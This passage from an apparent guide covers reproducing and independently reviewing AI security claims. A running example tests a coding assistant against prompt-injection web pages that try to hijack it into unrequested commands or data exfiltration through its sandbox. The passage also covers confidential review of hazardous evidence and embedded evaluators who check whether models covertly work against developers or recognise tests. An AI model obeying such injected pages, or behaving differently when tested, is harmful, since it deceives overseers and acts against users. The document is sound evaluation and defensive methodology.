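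Artefact review is also labour-intensive, and researchers have begun to automate it. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper and its code, then installs and runs the code in an isolated environment. The agent succeeded on 28% of the artefacts that people had been able to run. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't count on an agent to repair a badly prepared package. Heye and colleagues also note that rerunning code often misses faults in a study's design, such as testing only under laboratory conditions.

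There does not seem to be a comparable success rate for reproducing attacks on AI agents. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies, which they selected for having at least one public artefact. They list attack prompts or similar material for all 22 and code for 20, but evaluation scripts or configurations for only 8. They did not rerun the studies, and they warn that the availability of artefacts does not establish that they are complete or that anyone has reproduced the results.

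### Working models from software

Software developers have long faced the related problem of showing that the program people download came from the source code they can read. A build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program, often produces a slightly different file each time, for example because it records the date. In a reproducible build, everyone who uses the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. They can confirm this by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash.

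Several contributors to Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, build each release separately. They use Guix, a tool that fixes the versions of the compiler and everything else that goes into the build. Each contributor then publishes a signed statement, or attestation, of the hashes of the files they built. Users can check that several people have signed the hash of the file they downloaded. If an attacker tampered with one contributor's machine, that person's hashes would not match the others.

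Debian, a version of Linux, distributes tens of thousands of software packages, too many for volunteers to build by hand and sign in this way. Instead, independent parties can run rebuilders, servers that automatically rebuild the packages Debian has already published. A rebuilder recreates the original build environment from a record that Debian keeps and reports whether the new file matches the published one.

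Security researchers use written instructions for the same purpose. Authors who want a functional or reproduced badge at USENIX Security submit an artefact appendix, which explains how to set up the artefact and obtain the paper's results. Olszewski and colleagues followed the appendices of 19 papers from the 2022 conference and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most disagreements arose because the authors had given only the committee access to something, or because outside software had changed since the review.

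USENIX has since tightened its rules. In 2023, only 31% of the conference's papers earned any badge, according to secartifacts. By 2025, every accepted paper had to qualify for the availability badge by placing its artefacts in a permanent public archive. Checking that the artefacts work and reproduce the results is still optional for the 2026 conference.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, applies a similar idea to a running service. Apple records each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not secretly alter, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. It has also released the source code of some components. Before sending any data, the user's device requires the server to prove cryptographically that it is running a version in the log.

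| Working model | What an outsider can verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core's signed builds | Several people who built the program separately got the same file as the one on offer | Whether the source code is safe, and whether the signers are really independent of each other |
| Debian's rebuilders | A package already in circulation matches its source code | Whether the source code is safe, and why a package fails to match, which may be harmless |
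| USENIX Security's artefact appendix | Following the authors' instructions gives the paper's main results | Whether the method was sound, and whether the instructions will still work next year |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Which software a server runs, and how that software handles a user's data | Whether the hardware works as Apple describes, and whether the model resists hidden instructions |

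The coding assistant's filter and sandbox are ordinary software. If the developer publishes their source code and makes the builds reproducible, an outside team can confirm that it is testing filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2 as customers receive them. The model is harder to verify because nobody can realistically retrain it and get an identical file, and customers who use it over the internet never receive a file to hash. Unless the developer adopts something like Apple's system, those customers have to trust the developer's claim that the server is running snapshot 2.1.

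### What AI makes harder

Because a model's responses are partly random, an outside team may not reproduce the developer's numbers exactly. Small differences can grow in an agent, because each action affects what it sees next. Baek and colleagues note that an agent with the same model and prompts can act differently if its memory or its tools' responses change. Fixing the random choices helps where a provider allows it, but a hosted model's responses can still vary.

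The developer can deal with randomness by running each page several times, reporting a rate and releasing every log. An outsider can then recalculate that rate exactly from the logs and separately check whether new runs give a similar one. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a published archive that separates results others can rerun from those they can only reanalyse. A package should also separate the two kinds of result, because recalculating a rate from the logs cannot reveal problems in how the developer produced them.

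A provider can also change or withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody can repeat the test. The developer should promise to keep the tested snapshot available for a stated period, such as a year. An older version of ACM's policy, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), partly addresses the problem of material that authors cannot release by instructing them to explain how to obtain proprietary artefacts and to include substitutes for proprietary data.

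The coding assistant's developer could also run its 1,000 pages on a model that anyone can download and include those results in the package. Outsiders could then check that the harness still works after snapshot 2.1 is no longer available, although results from the substitute model would not measure the product's security.

Many AI tests use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge can change too, so the developer should use a simpler check where one is available. Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's response, attacks that change an agent's goal or chosen action, and attacks that have a verifiable effect on the system. A script can detect most verifiable effects by comparing the project's files before and after the run and reading the log of commands and connections. If a test needs a judge, the developer should name its exact snapshot,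 publish its instructions and include a sample of answers labelled by people, so that outsiders can measure the judge's accuracy.

Reproducing a result can take too much time or money. In its guidance for reviewers at a 2023 computer-architecture conference, cTuning (2023) warns that retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so not every artefact can earn the reproduced badge. Testing a trained model costs much less, but an outside team may still hesitate to pay for 1,000 agent sessions.

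The developer can therefore offer a shorter test, with one page from each of the 100 templates, at about a tenth of the cost of the full test. If every page is clean, the cautious upper bound is 2.95%, the same as for the full test. The team could also quickly check whether it had installed everything correctly by using a few pages known to hijack the unprotected model.

Finally, a provider may refuse the testers' requests or close their account, because an account that sends hundreds of hostile pages looks like an attacker's. If the team counts those refusals as failed attacks, the product will look more secure than it is. The developer should give testers an approved account that is exempt from suspension but otherwise has the same protections as a customer's. The harness should record the provider's refusals separately from failed attacks. If the approved account has weaker filters than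 a customer's, the team should report that as a difference from the product.

### A reproduction template

The template below records what an outside team needs to know before it starts and what it should report afterwards. The developer fills in the fields from the top through time and cost and publishes them before the outside team starts, and the outside team fills in the rest. The example entries are for claim 1, the result on 1,000 pages.

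| Field | What it records | Entry for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | The claim in the inventory that the test supports | Claim 1 |
| Snapshot | Exact versions, and how long they will stay available | Model snapshot 2.1, filter 1.4, sandbox 1.2; available for 12 months after release |
| Artefact hashes | A fingerprint of every file in the package | Hashes of the pages, harness, scoring script, test project and logs |
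| Harness settings | Everything else that could affect a run | Default settings; no approval of actions; empty memory; test project restored after each page |
| Attack budget | How many attempts the attacker gets, and what they may change between them | 100 templates with 10 variants each; one run per page; no revisions |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a successful attack | A command, file change or connection that the page demanded and the user did not; connections that the sandbox blocked go in a separate count |
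| Expected result and tolerance | The developer's result, and how far another may differ from it | 0 successes in 1,000; up to 4 is statistically compatible, but report any success |
| Time and cost | What a full run and a shorter one require | Full run: 10 hours and $300; one page per template: 1 hour and $30 |
| Deviations | Anything the outside team did differently | "We used Linux instead of macOS and a newer version of the web server." |
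| Ties to the developer | Money, staff, equipment or help that the two share | "The developer paid the model fees and answered two questions. We have no staff in common." |
| Failure report | Where the attempt failed, with the logs | "Installed and ran. Result outside tolerance. Logs attached." |

The hashes let the two teams confirm that they used the same files. Without them, the developer could quietly correct a page after the outside team had downloaded the package, and neither team would know why their results differed.

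The harness settings will probably take the longest to write. Baek and colleagues recommend recording an agent's tools and their versions, its permissions, its initial memory, the state of its environment, and a trace of its actions. For example, if the developer's test project already contained a list of approved addresses, a team that started with an empty list would be testing a stricter sandbox.

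The tolerance, or how far reproduced results may differ from the reported ones, has to suit the wording of the claim. Under the ETAPS criteria, a difference in results matters if it would change the paper's main claims. If the claim is that a system "prevents prompt injection", the tolerance would have to be zero, because one successful attack contradicts it. A claim about the rate of successful attacks can still hold if a few succeed. The developer should set the tolerance before the outside team starts.

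People often overlook how a package depends on its developers. Tiltack and colleagues present a protocol for checking that an AI-assisted publication still matches the evidence and approval behind it. They released their code and test records, but state that rerunning the package on the same machine does not establish independent evaluation. A package can work on its developers' machine because of a file or password they forgot to include. Developers who rerun their own package would also probably repeat any mistakes they made in interpreting the result.

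Tiltack and colleagues also disclose subtler ties. In one of their tests, three software builds agreed, but the same AI coding agent had modified all three beforehand, partly by checking them against expected results already available to it. The lead author also declares that he coordinates projects using the system and expects to join a company whose engineers implemented it. Readers need to know about these ties to judge how far the agreement counts as independent confirmation, even though the ties do not make the results wrong.

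An employee who reruns the test on the developer's servers is only repeating it, even if they work in a different office. A contractor using their own equipment can reproduce the result independently, even if the developer pays them, but the payment should be reported in the template. A team with no connection to the developer would provide even better evidence, especially if it chose the date and published without asking for approval.

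The failure report should say which stage the outside team reached. Olszewski and colleagues distinguished between artefacts that did not run, those that ran with something missing, and those that ran but gave different results. Only the last is evidence against a claim. If the harness fails to install, the team learns that the package is poor but not whether the assistant is secure. The developer should agree in advance that the team may publish any of these outcomes, because otherwise readers will mostly hear about successes. If some of the material is too dangerous to publish, the team may have to work under confidentiality.

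### When two teams get different results

Suppose an outside team runs the 1,000 pages once each on its own equipment and sees 4 successful attacks, where the developer saw none. This result refutes the slogan "prevents prompt injection". Claim 1 is still true, since it describes only the developer's test, but quoting it without the new result would mislead readers.

The difference between the two results is not statistically significant. If the two tests were equivalent, each successful attack would be equally likely to occur in either team's run, so the chance that all four would occur in the outside team's run is about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.062, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A fifth success would have lowered the p-value to 0.031, which is why the template sets the tolerance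 at four.

The outside team's result is also consistent with a true rate below 0.30%, the developer's upper bound if all the pages are independent. Four successes in 1,000 is a rate of 0.40%, but a system with a true rate of 0.30% would produce four or more successes in about 35% of such tests. The one-sided 95% lower bound from the outside team's result is about 0.14%. If the two tests were equivalent, the teams could combine them into 4 successes in 2,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.46%. That figure would describe the same 1,000 pages more accurately, but it would not cover new kinds of attack.

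A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. If the true success rate were 0.5% in the outside team's setup and zero in the developer's, the outside team would see the five or more successes needed to exceed the tolerance only about 56% of the time. So the developer can't dismiss the four successes as chance just because the p-value is above 0.05.

These calculations also treat every page as independent. If all four successes came from variants of one template, the fairer comparison is between 1 template in 100 and none in 100, which gives a p-value of 0.5, very weak evidence that the two setups differ. The developer still learns which template to study.

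The teams can learn more by each running the four successful pages another 50 times. If both see similar success rates on those pages, chance probably explains why the developer saw no successes the first time. If the attacks nearly always succeed for the outside team and never for the developer, the two setups differ, and the teams can start by checking the harness settings and deviations.

They should also check what the four attacks did. If each one changed code in the open project, the attacks exploited a limitation the developer had already disclosed, and the claim about the sandbox is unaffected. But if one sent data out through the sandbox to an unapproved address, it would refute the developer's view of the sandbox as a boundary. It would also meet the developer's stated condition for withdrawing claim 3, that the defences are adequate for a preview.

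## Evidence that cannot be published

An outside team needs the pages to rerun the coding assistant's test, but the developer has a good reason to withhold some of them. The three templates that hijack the unprotected model may work equally well on a competitor's assistant, and anyone who downloaded them would have 30 ready-made attack pages.

The pages that are most dangerous to publish are also the only ones that tested the filter and the sandbox. The package would still look convincing without them. An outsider who ran the other 970 pages and saw no unauthorised action could count 97 independent trials and report an upper bound of 3.04%, barely above the original 2.95%.

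Other developers face this conflict with more at stake. Details of an unpatched vulnerability help attackers before users can install a fix, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain usable instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion", in which the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers usually release the code, the model and a fixed test set for an ordinary image-recognition result, but typically release only a paragraph of prose for a claim that a red team found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons.

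### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

To deal with this, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure, each of which limits how strong a claim the evidence can support.

| Tier | When authors may use it | What they provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, version identifiers, and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
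| Controlled | Release would create a material risk, but confidential review is feasible | The artefacts, to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary, reasons for redactions and the scope of the review, to everyone | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons why nobody outside can see the evidence | Context or description only |

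Authors who cannot show their evidence even in confidence may still mention the result, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. The proposal's term for this is "right-scaling the claim".

The coding assistant's developer could put 97 templates in the public tier and three in the controlled tier. The script that tested the sandbox can be public because it is no use to an attacker. If contracts forbid the developer to show anyone its logs from an early customer trial, it may still say that those customers reported no attacks, but it should not offer this as a reason to release the preview.

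A panel of five to seven people would review controlled evidence that concerns weapons, cyber attacks, deception or other severe risks. A single expert could review material that is sensitive but not hazardous. Panel members would come from universities and national AI institutes, and the detailed protocol also allows members from independent evaluation organisations that do not get most of their funding from one developer. Members would have to step aside if they had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the submitting organisation in the past two. They would also have to step aside if they owned shares in the organisation, other than through an ordinary index fund, or had a close relative on its staff.

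An outside host, such as a government institute, would keep the files in a secure environment and log everyone who opened them. It would also remove the authors' names before the panel saw anything, although the panel could often guess them because few organisations build such models.

The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. For the example inventory described earlier, the panel would accept the claim that the invented model stays below its danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts, but would add three caveats. First, the automated judge disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors had not allowed for this. At that rate, the judge would disagree with reviewers on about 190 of the 2,400 prompts, so the claim is reliable only if the model scored well below the threshold. Second, the authors had not tested the model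 as an agent. Third, they had not checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

Accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who justified their tier poorly would have to revise the paper. If they refused to change the tier, the reviewers would weaken the claim in their summary and the paper would get the "Restricted Claim" label. The conference would reject a paper outright if its authors had claimed in bad faith that they needed confidentiality.

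A single label suits a paper better than a product release, where the evidence is often mixed. Calling the coding assistant's release "Confidentially Reviewed" would understate the evidence for its sandbox test, but "Publicly Reproducible" would imply that the three missing templates were available. The developer should label each claim separately in its inventory.

### Objections to confidential review

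Confidential material can leak. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards, reviewers of classified research and the teams that coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities already handle dangerous or private information this way. Their protocol also forbids local copies. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so a developer could reasonably keep the most sensitive material in the restricted tier, provided it also accepts the weaker claim.

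Reviewers may also be too close to the companies they review, because few people have the expertise and many of those who do have worked with AI developers. The proposal relies on fixed terms and the recusal rules to prevent this. The recusal rules cover past and present ties, but not a reviewer's hope of working for the company later.

The proposed pilot would take at most five papers a year and need 200 to 300 hours of panel time. That gives each member about 6 to 12 hours per paper, which is enough to read the prompts and a sample of the logs but probably not enough to rerun a test. The estimate doesn't include the secure facilities, which the host would have to provide.

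Finally, companies could avoid the scheme by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to allow even confidential review. The first point may be true of research papers, but the coding assistant's developer doesn't need a conference to sell its product, so pressure on it would have to come from its customers or the law.

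### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A developer that cannot publish a document today can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that the document existed today. The commitment uses the same kind of hash that identifies the files in a reproduction package.

Suppose the coding assistant's tests reveal a flaw in a library that many other products use, and the library's maintainers need 90 days to fix it. The developer writes a report, m, and generates a long random string, r. It joins the two and computes

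c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "followed by". The developer publishes c with the release and keeps r and m secret. After 90 days it publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The developer cannot swap in a different report, because finding any two texts with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The random string keeps the report secret in the meantime. If a report containing only a file name and a line number were hashed alone, an attacker could hash every plausible combination until one matched. With a random 256-bit string in front of the report, the attacker would have to guess the string too.

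When the hashes match, readers know that the text existed when the developer published c and that nobody has altered it since. The date is only as reliable as the place where c appeared, so the developer should publish c somewhere it cannot backdate entries. The match does not show who wrote the report or whether it is true or complete.

A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of 20 conflicting predictions and later open only the one that came true. To rule this out, developers should state how many commitments they have made, describe in general terms what each covers, and give a date by which they will open them all. Hashing the coding assistant's three withheld templates separately would let its developer release each template as soon as it was harmless.

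Readers cannot check the claim until the developer opens the commitment. In the meantime, someone who reviews the evidence confidentially can publish the hash of each file they examined, so that readers can later confirm that the developer released those same files.

### Claims about unpatched vulnerabilities

A commitment leaves out much of what readers need to judge whether a model is good at finding vulnerabilities. Suppose a developer announces that its model has found 200 vulnerabilities and commits to a report on each. Once the developer reveals the reports, readers can confirm that it had all 200 when it made the commitment, and can investigate whether the flaws are real. They still don't know how many false alarms the model raised. If it flagged 2,000 suspected flaws and staff discarded 1,800 as false alarms, it was wrong nine times out of ten. Readers also can't tell how many of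 the same flaws an existing scanning tool would have found.

The developer could publish the false-positive rate and a comparison with existing tools immediately, since neither would help anyone attack unpatched software. The need to protect vulnerability details is therefore a poor reason to omit either figure.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much can remain uncheckable even when a developer cooperates. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment. AISI and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published independent evaluations. However, Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied substantially on its own methods to evaluate the model's capabilities. Outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues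 chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure that can currently be observed.

An outside institute can partly get around the secrecy by running its own tests. If it finds similar abilities using different tasks, it has supported the capability claim without seeing the developer's confidential evidence. But it has not confirmed the developer's specific numbers, and it may learn little about safeguards it was not allowed to examine.

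### What an outside assessor can see

How much an assessor can confirm depends on what the developer lets them see. This may be only the model's outputs, or also its weights, training data and development records. More access allows a better assessment but also creates more risks.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, address this for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They identify seven risks of giving outsiders access:

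- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the assessment has ended

Hurel and colleagues use an Access–Risk Matrix to rate the severity of these risks for six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need for only as long as they need it. The framework covers private evaluators of closed models, not regulators or models that anyone can download.

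This gives an assessor a way to contest a blanket refusal. A reviewer of the coding assistant's three withheld templates needs the pages, the logs and an account on the product, but not the model's weights, so the developer cannot cite the risk of model theft to justify refusing. If the developer is still worried that the pages could leak, it could have the reviewer work on a machine it controls. The reviewer should then disclose this in the review, because the developer could tamper with that machine.

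*Frontier AI Auditing* grades the depth of an audit with AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the developer. An assessor who spends four days with files the developer selected provides assurance near the lower end. "Independently audited" applies to both extremes, so a release that uses the phrase should also give the level or describe the assessor's access.

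### Who controls the report

An assessor with good access may still be unable to publish what they found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators embedded in a company for weeks or months should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked that evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation. They also asked for several evaluators with different views. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.

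OpenAI published its own principles a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included time for a company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a short delay is normal when researchers find a software vulnerability, but it becomes a form of control if the company can keep extending it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators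 had progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

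Approval rights over new evaluators matter most, because the public has least reason to trust the relationship when the first report appears. Redaction is easier to defend, but readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge the risk. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests a workable division in which a company may correct errors, add evidence and point out security risks, while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions. Where publication could cause harm, an independent expert would decide what to leave out, and the public version would record the reasons and any material disagreement.

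A company can influence a report even without a right to approve it. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, investigated OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from OpenAI's redactions. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced what they chose to write and redact. Few evaluators disclose this much, and the disclosure gives readers a specific reason to look for softened wording.

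OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will spend four months inside the company. Transluce, another research organisation, announced a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

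Apollo's terms are public in unusual detail, partly because Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the work's conditions and limits as essential. thezvi quotes the main provisions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and they can be compared with the requests of the open letter's signatories.

| Question | Open letter | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
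|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | Whatever senior staff doing comparable work can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Whom can they talk to? | Relevant staff, candidly and one to one | Pre-approved staff; others on request |
| What can the company redact? | Named categories of sensitive information, for a limited time | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
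| Can they publish what staff tell them? | Yes, subject to the same limits on redaction | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently; Apollo may disclose a refusal |
| Can they explain the terms? | Yes | Yes |

Critics said this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The founder of another safety group pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessment team. Mother Jones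 disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomed the pilots but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The terms let Apollo say when a redaction or a refusal has weakened its conclusions. This is valuable because readers can then lower their confidence without seeing the missing evidence. Transluce will reportedly be unable to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which readers should remember if its report finds no serious problem.

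Contracts are only one source of influence. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how staff and board members move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund safety research. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, arguing that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back.

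Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are captured. The ties he describes give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding. A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Full disclosure is a reasonable minimum and should include job offers and hopes of future work as well as past payments.

### What laws and agreements require

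The law leaves most of these terms to the parties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator.

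California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require an audit. Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Smaller companies that the law does not cover could easily adopt the same rule.

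The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Reuters reported that the signatories did not specify how such reviews should work. OpenAI said its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord gives so little detail, it would be hard to argue that even a six-week review with narrow access fails to meet it.

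### What to disclose about a confidential review

A developer that relies on a confidential review should therefore publish its terms, whether or not a law obliges it to. The coding assistant's developer hires a security firm to examine the three withheld templates. The firm reruns the 30 pages with the filter and the sandbox on and sees no unauthorised action. The developer could publish this record with the release:

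| Question | Entry for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the evidence? | "Two engineers from an outside security firm. Neither has worked for us, and we will not offer either of them a job for a year." |
| Who paid? | "We paid a fixed fee in advance. The firm has no other business with us." |
| What did they see? | "The three templates, all 30 pages, the logs, the filter's source code and a customer account, over four days. The hashes of the files are in our package." |
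| What did we withhold from them? | "Logs from an early customer trial, because our contracts forbid us to share them." |
| What is missing from the public version? | "The text of the three templates. We will publish it in six months, or sooner if the affected competitors fix the problem." |
| Who could edit the report? | "We could correct facts and ask for redactions. We could not approve the report or change its conclusions. We asked for one redaction, and the firm agreed." |
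| What do we still disagree about? | "The firm thinks users should approve every command. We do not require this in the preview, and the report gives the firm's reasons." |

The entry on what the developer withheld from the reviewers is the easiest to forget, because the public cannot notice that files it never knew about are missing, and reviewers may not notice either. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts from OpenAI only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of everything that exists before asking to see any of it.

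The review also does not strengthen the statistical evidence. Someone outside the company has confirmed the result, but it still rests on three templates. To support a stronger claim about the filter and the sandbox, the developer needs more templates that work against the unprotected model, and it would probably have to keep those confidential too.

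## Writing a guide for reviewers

The security firm's two engineers had four days to examine three templates, and the developer gave them most of what they needed. Most reviewers of the coding assistant will have less help. A typical reviewer is a security engineer whose company's programmers want the preview, and who has one day to decide whether to allow it.

The assistant's ordinary documentation follows the order in which people use the product, from installing it to changing its settings and approving addresses. To check the sandbox claim, the engineer needs the wording of the claim, the script that tested it, the log, the rules for approving addresses and the list of known limits, which are in several documents. A reviewer guide gathers them under the claim. It also explains how to try to prove the claim wrong, which users rarely need to know, and what the reviewer's approval will mean.

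### What reviewers receive, do and sign

Engineers have long reviewed each other's work under written instructions. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts open-source software for running services in the cloud, and its security group, TAG-Security, assesses that software with its developers. The group's *Security reviewer* describes the reviewer's role. At the IETF, which publishes internet protocols, members of a security directorate review drafts before publication. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, asks designers to work through its *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025) early in designing a new feature.

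People who checked artefacts for the 2025 USENIX Security conference worked from secartifacts' *Evaluator guide*. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool records who has reviewed the outside packages, called crates, that a Rust program relies on, and Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines what those reviewers certify.

| Practice | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer signs or records |
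|---|---|---|---|
| CNCF TAG-Security | The project's own written assessment of its security | Looks for hidden assumptions, underestimated risks and design flaws | A declaration of conflicts of interest, and an assessment written jointly with the project |
| IETF security directorate | A numbered draft | Looks for problems that the directors of the security area should know about | A review with one of five results, from "Ready" to "Not ready" |
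| W3C | The designers' answers to 22 questions | Uses the answers to review the design | Nothing on the questionnaire, which only prepares for the review |
| USENIX, as secartifacts describes it | The paper, its artefact, and an appendix that lists the main claims | Checks the set-up, audits the code and reruns the experiments | A recommendation, with reasons, on each badge the authors requested |
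| Mozilla's cargo-vet | One version of a crate, or the changes between two versions | Reads enough of the code to judge it against a written criterion | An entry with the reviewer's name, the version and the criterion |

These reviews serve different people, which affects what a reviewer should report. The IETF has about 50 security reviewers for roughly 20 documents a month. Their main task is to help the area directors focus on the documents that need attention, and their secondary task is to improve the documents. Reviews that find no problems are therefore useful, and reviewers have to send them too.

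USENIX's reviewers worked with the authors to get each artefact working. Authors could fix anything during the review, and secartifacts tells reviewers to judge the final version, regardless of how many problems they met. That makes sense when the aim is a working artefact. But a company deciding whether to buy the coding assistant should want to know how many problems the reviewers met, because a product that needed a dozen security fixes during a short review probably has more faults to find.

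### What the guide should contain

Reviewers need the threat model before anything else. The IETF calls the system's environment and its threats the most important question in a security analysis. Unless a draft specifies otherwise, its reviewers assume an attacker who can alter, drop or forge any message. The coding assistant's developer could set a similar default, with reviewers assuming that the attacker knows how the filter works and can revise a page after each attempt unless the guide specifies otherwise.

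Authors who know a subject well can forget to describe the attacker. In a review for the directorate, Lonvick (2026) found that a draft about proxy configuration was comprehensive and that its authors "appear to be deeply involved in the subject". But Lonvick asked for a threat model, and couldn't see what would stop an attacker from sitting between two computers and altering their messages. Lonvick rated the draft "Ready with Issues", which means an area director may need to raise a formal objection or look more closely.

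A table after the threat model links each claim to its evidence and to a check. CNCF TAG-Security's *Joint-assessment Outline* includes a table organised by threat instead. Each row is a component that might be attacked, each column is a component that an attacker might control, and each cell describes the defence. Some cells in the sample table say "NONE", for example where an attacker who controls the main server can issue new identities at will.

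A table of threats has an empty cell wherever the developer made no claim, whereas a list of claims simply omits the threat. The coding assistant's developer could make a table with rows for project code, files elsewhere on the machine, and the user's decisions, and columns for web pages, files that arrive with a package, and command output. Filling it in would show that the filter does nothing about two of the three columns.

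The guide should also separate a short first check from the full review. USENIX's reviewers began with a "kick the tires" period to check that they had the artefact, the hardware and a plan for evaluating it. The purpose of the short check is to give authors time to fix an installation problem before it takes up the reviewer's day. secartifacts lets reviewers refuse a badge to an artefact that requires unreasonable effort, such as editing five files and running four commands on three machines for each of 50 data points.

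In the full review, reviewers rerun the tests and also audit the code, as USENIX's reviewers had to, because a program can print the right numbers without doing what the paper describes. For example, the coding assistant's harness would report no successful attacks if its scoring script never flagged anything.

Reviewers should compare their results with the claim, which may be looser than the reported number. In an invented example from the sample review in secartifacts' guide, the reviewer measured 4,400 operations a second for the authors' system, slightly below the paper's figure, and 3,500 for the baseline. The claim was that the system is at least as fast as the baseline, so the reviewer recommended the badge and explained the difference from the paper's figure.

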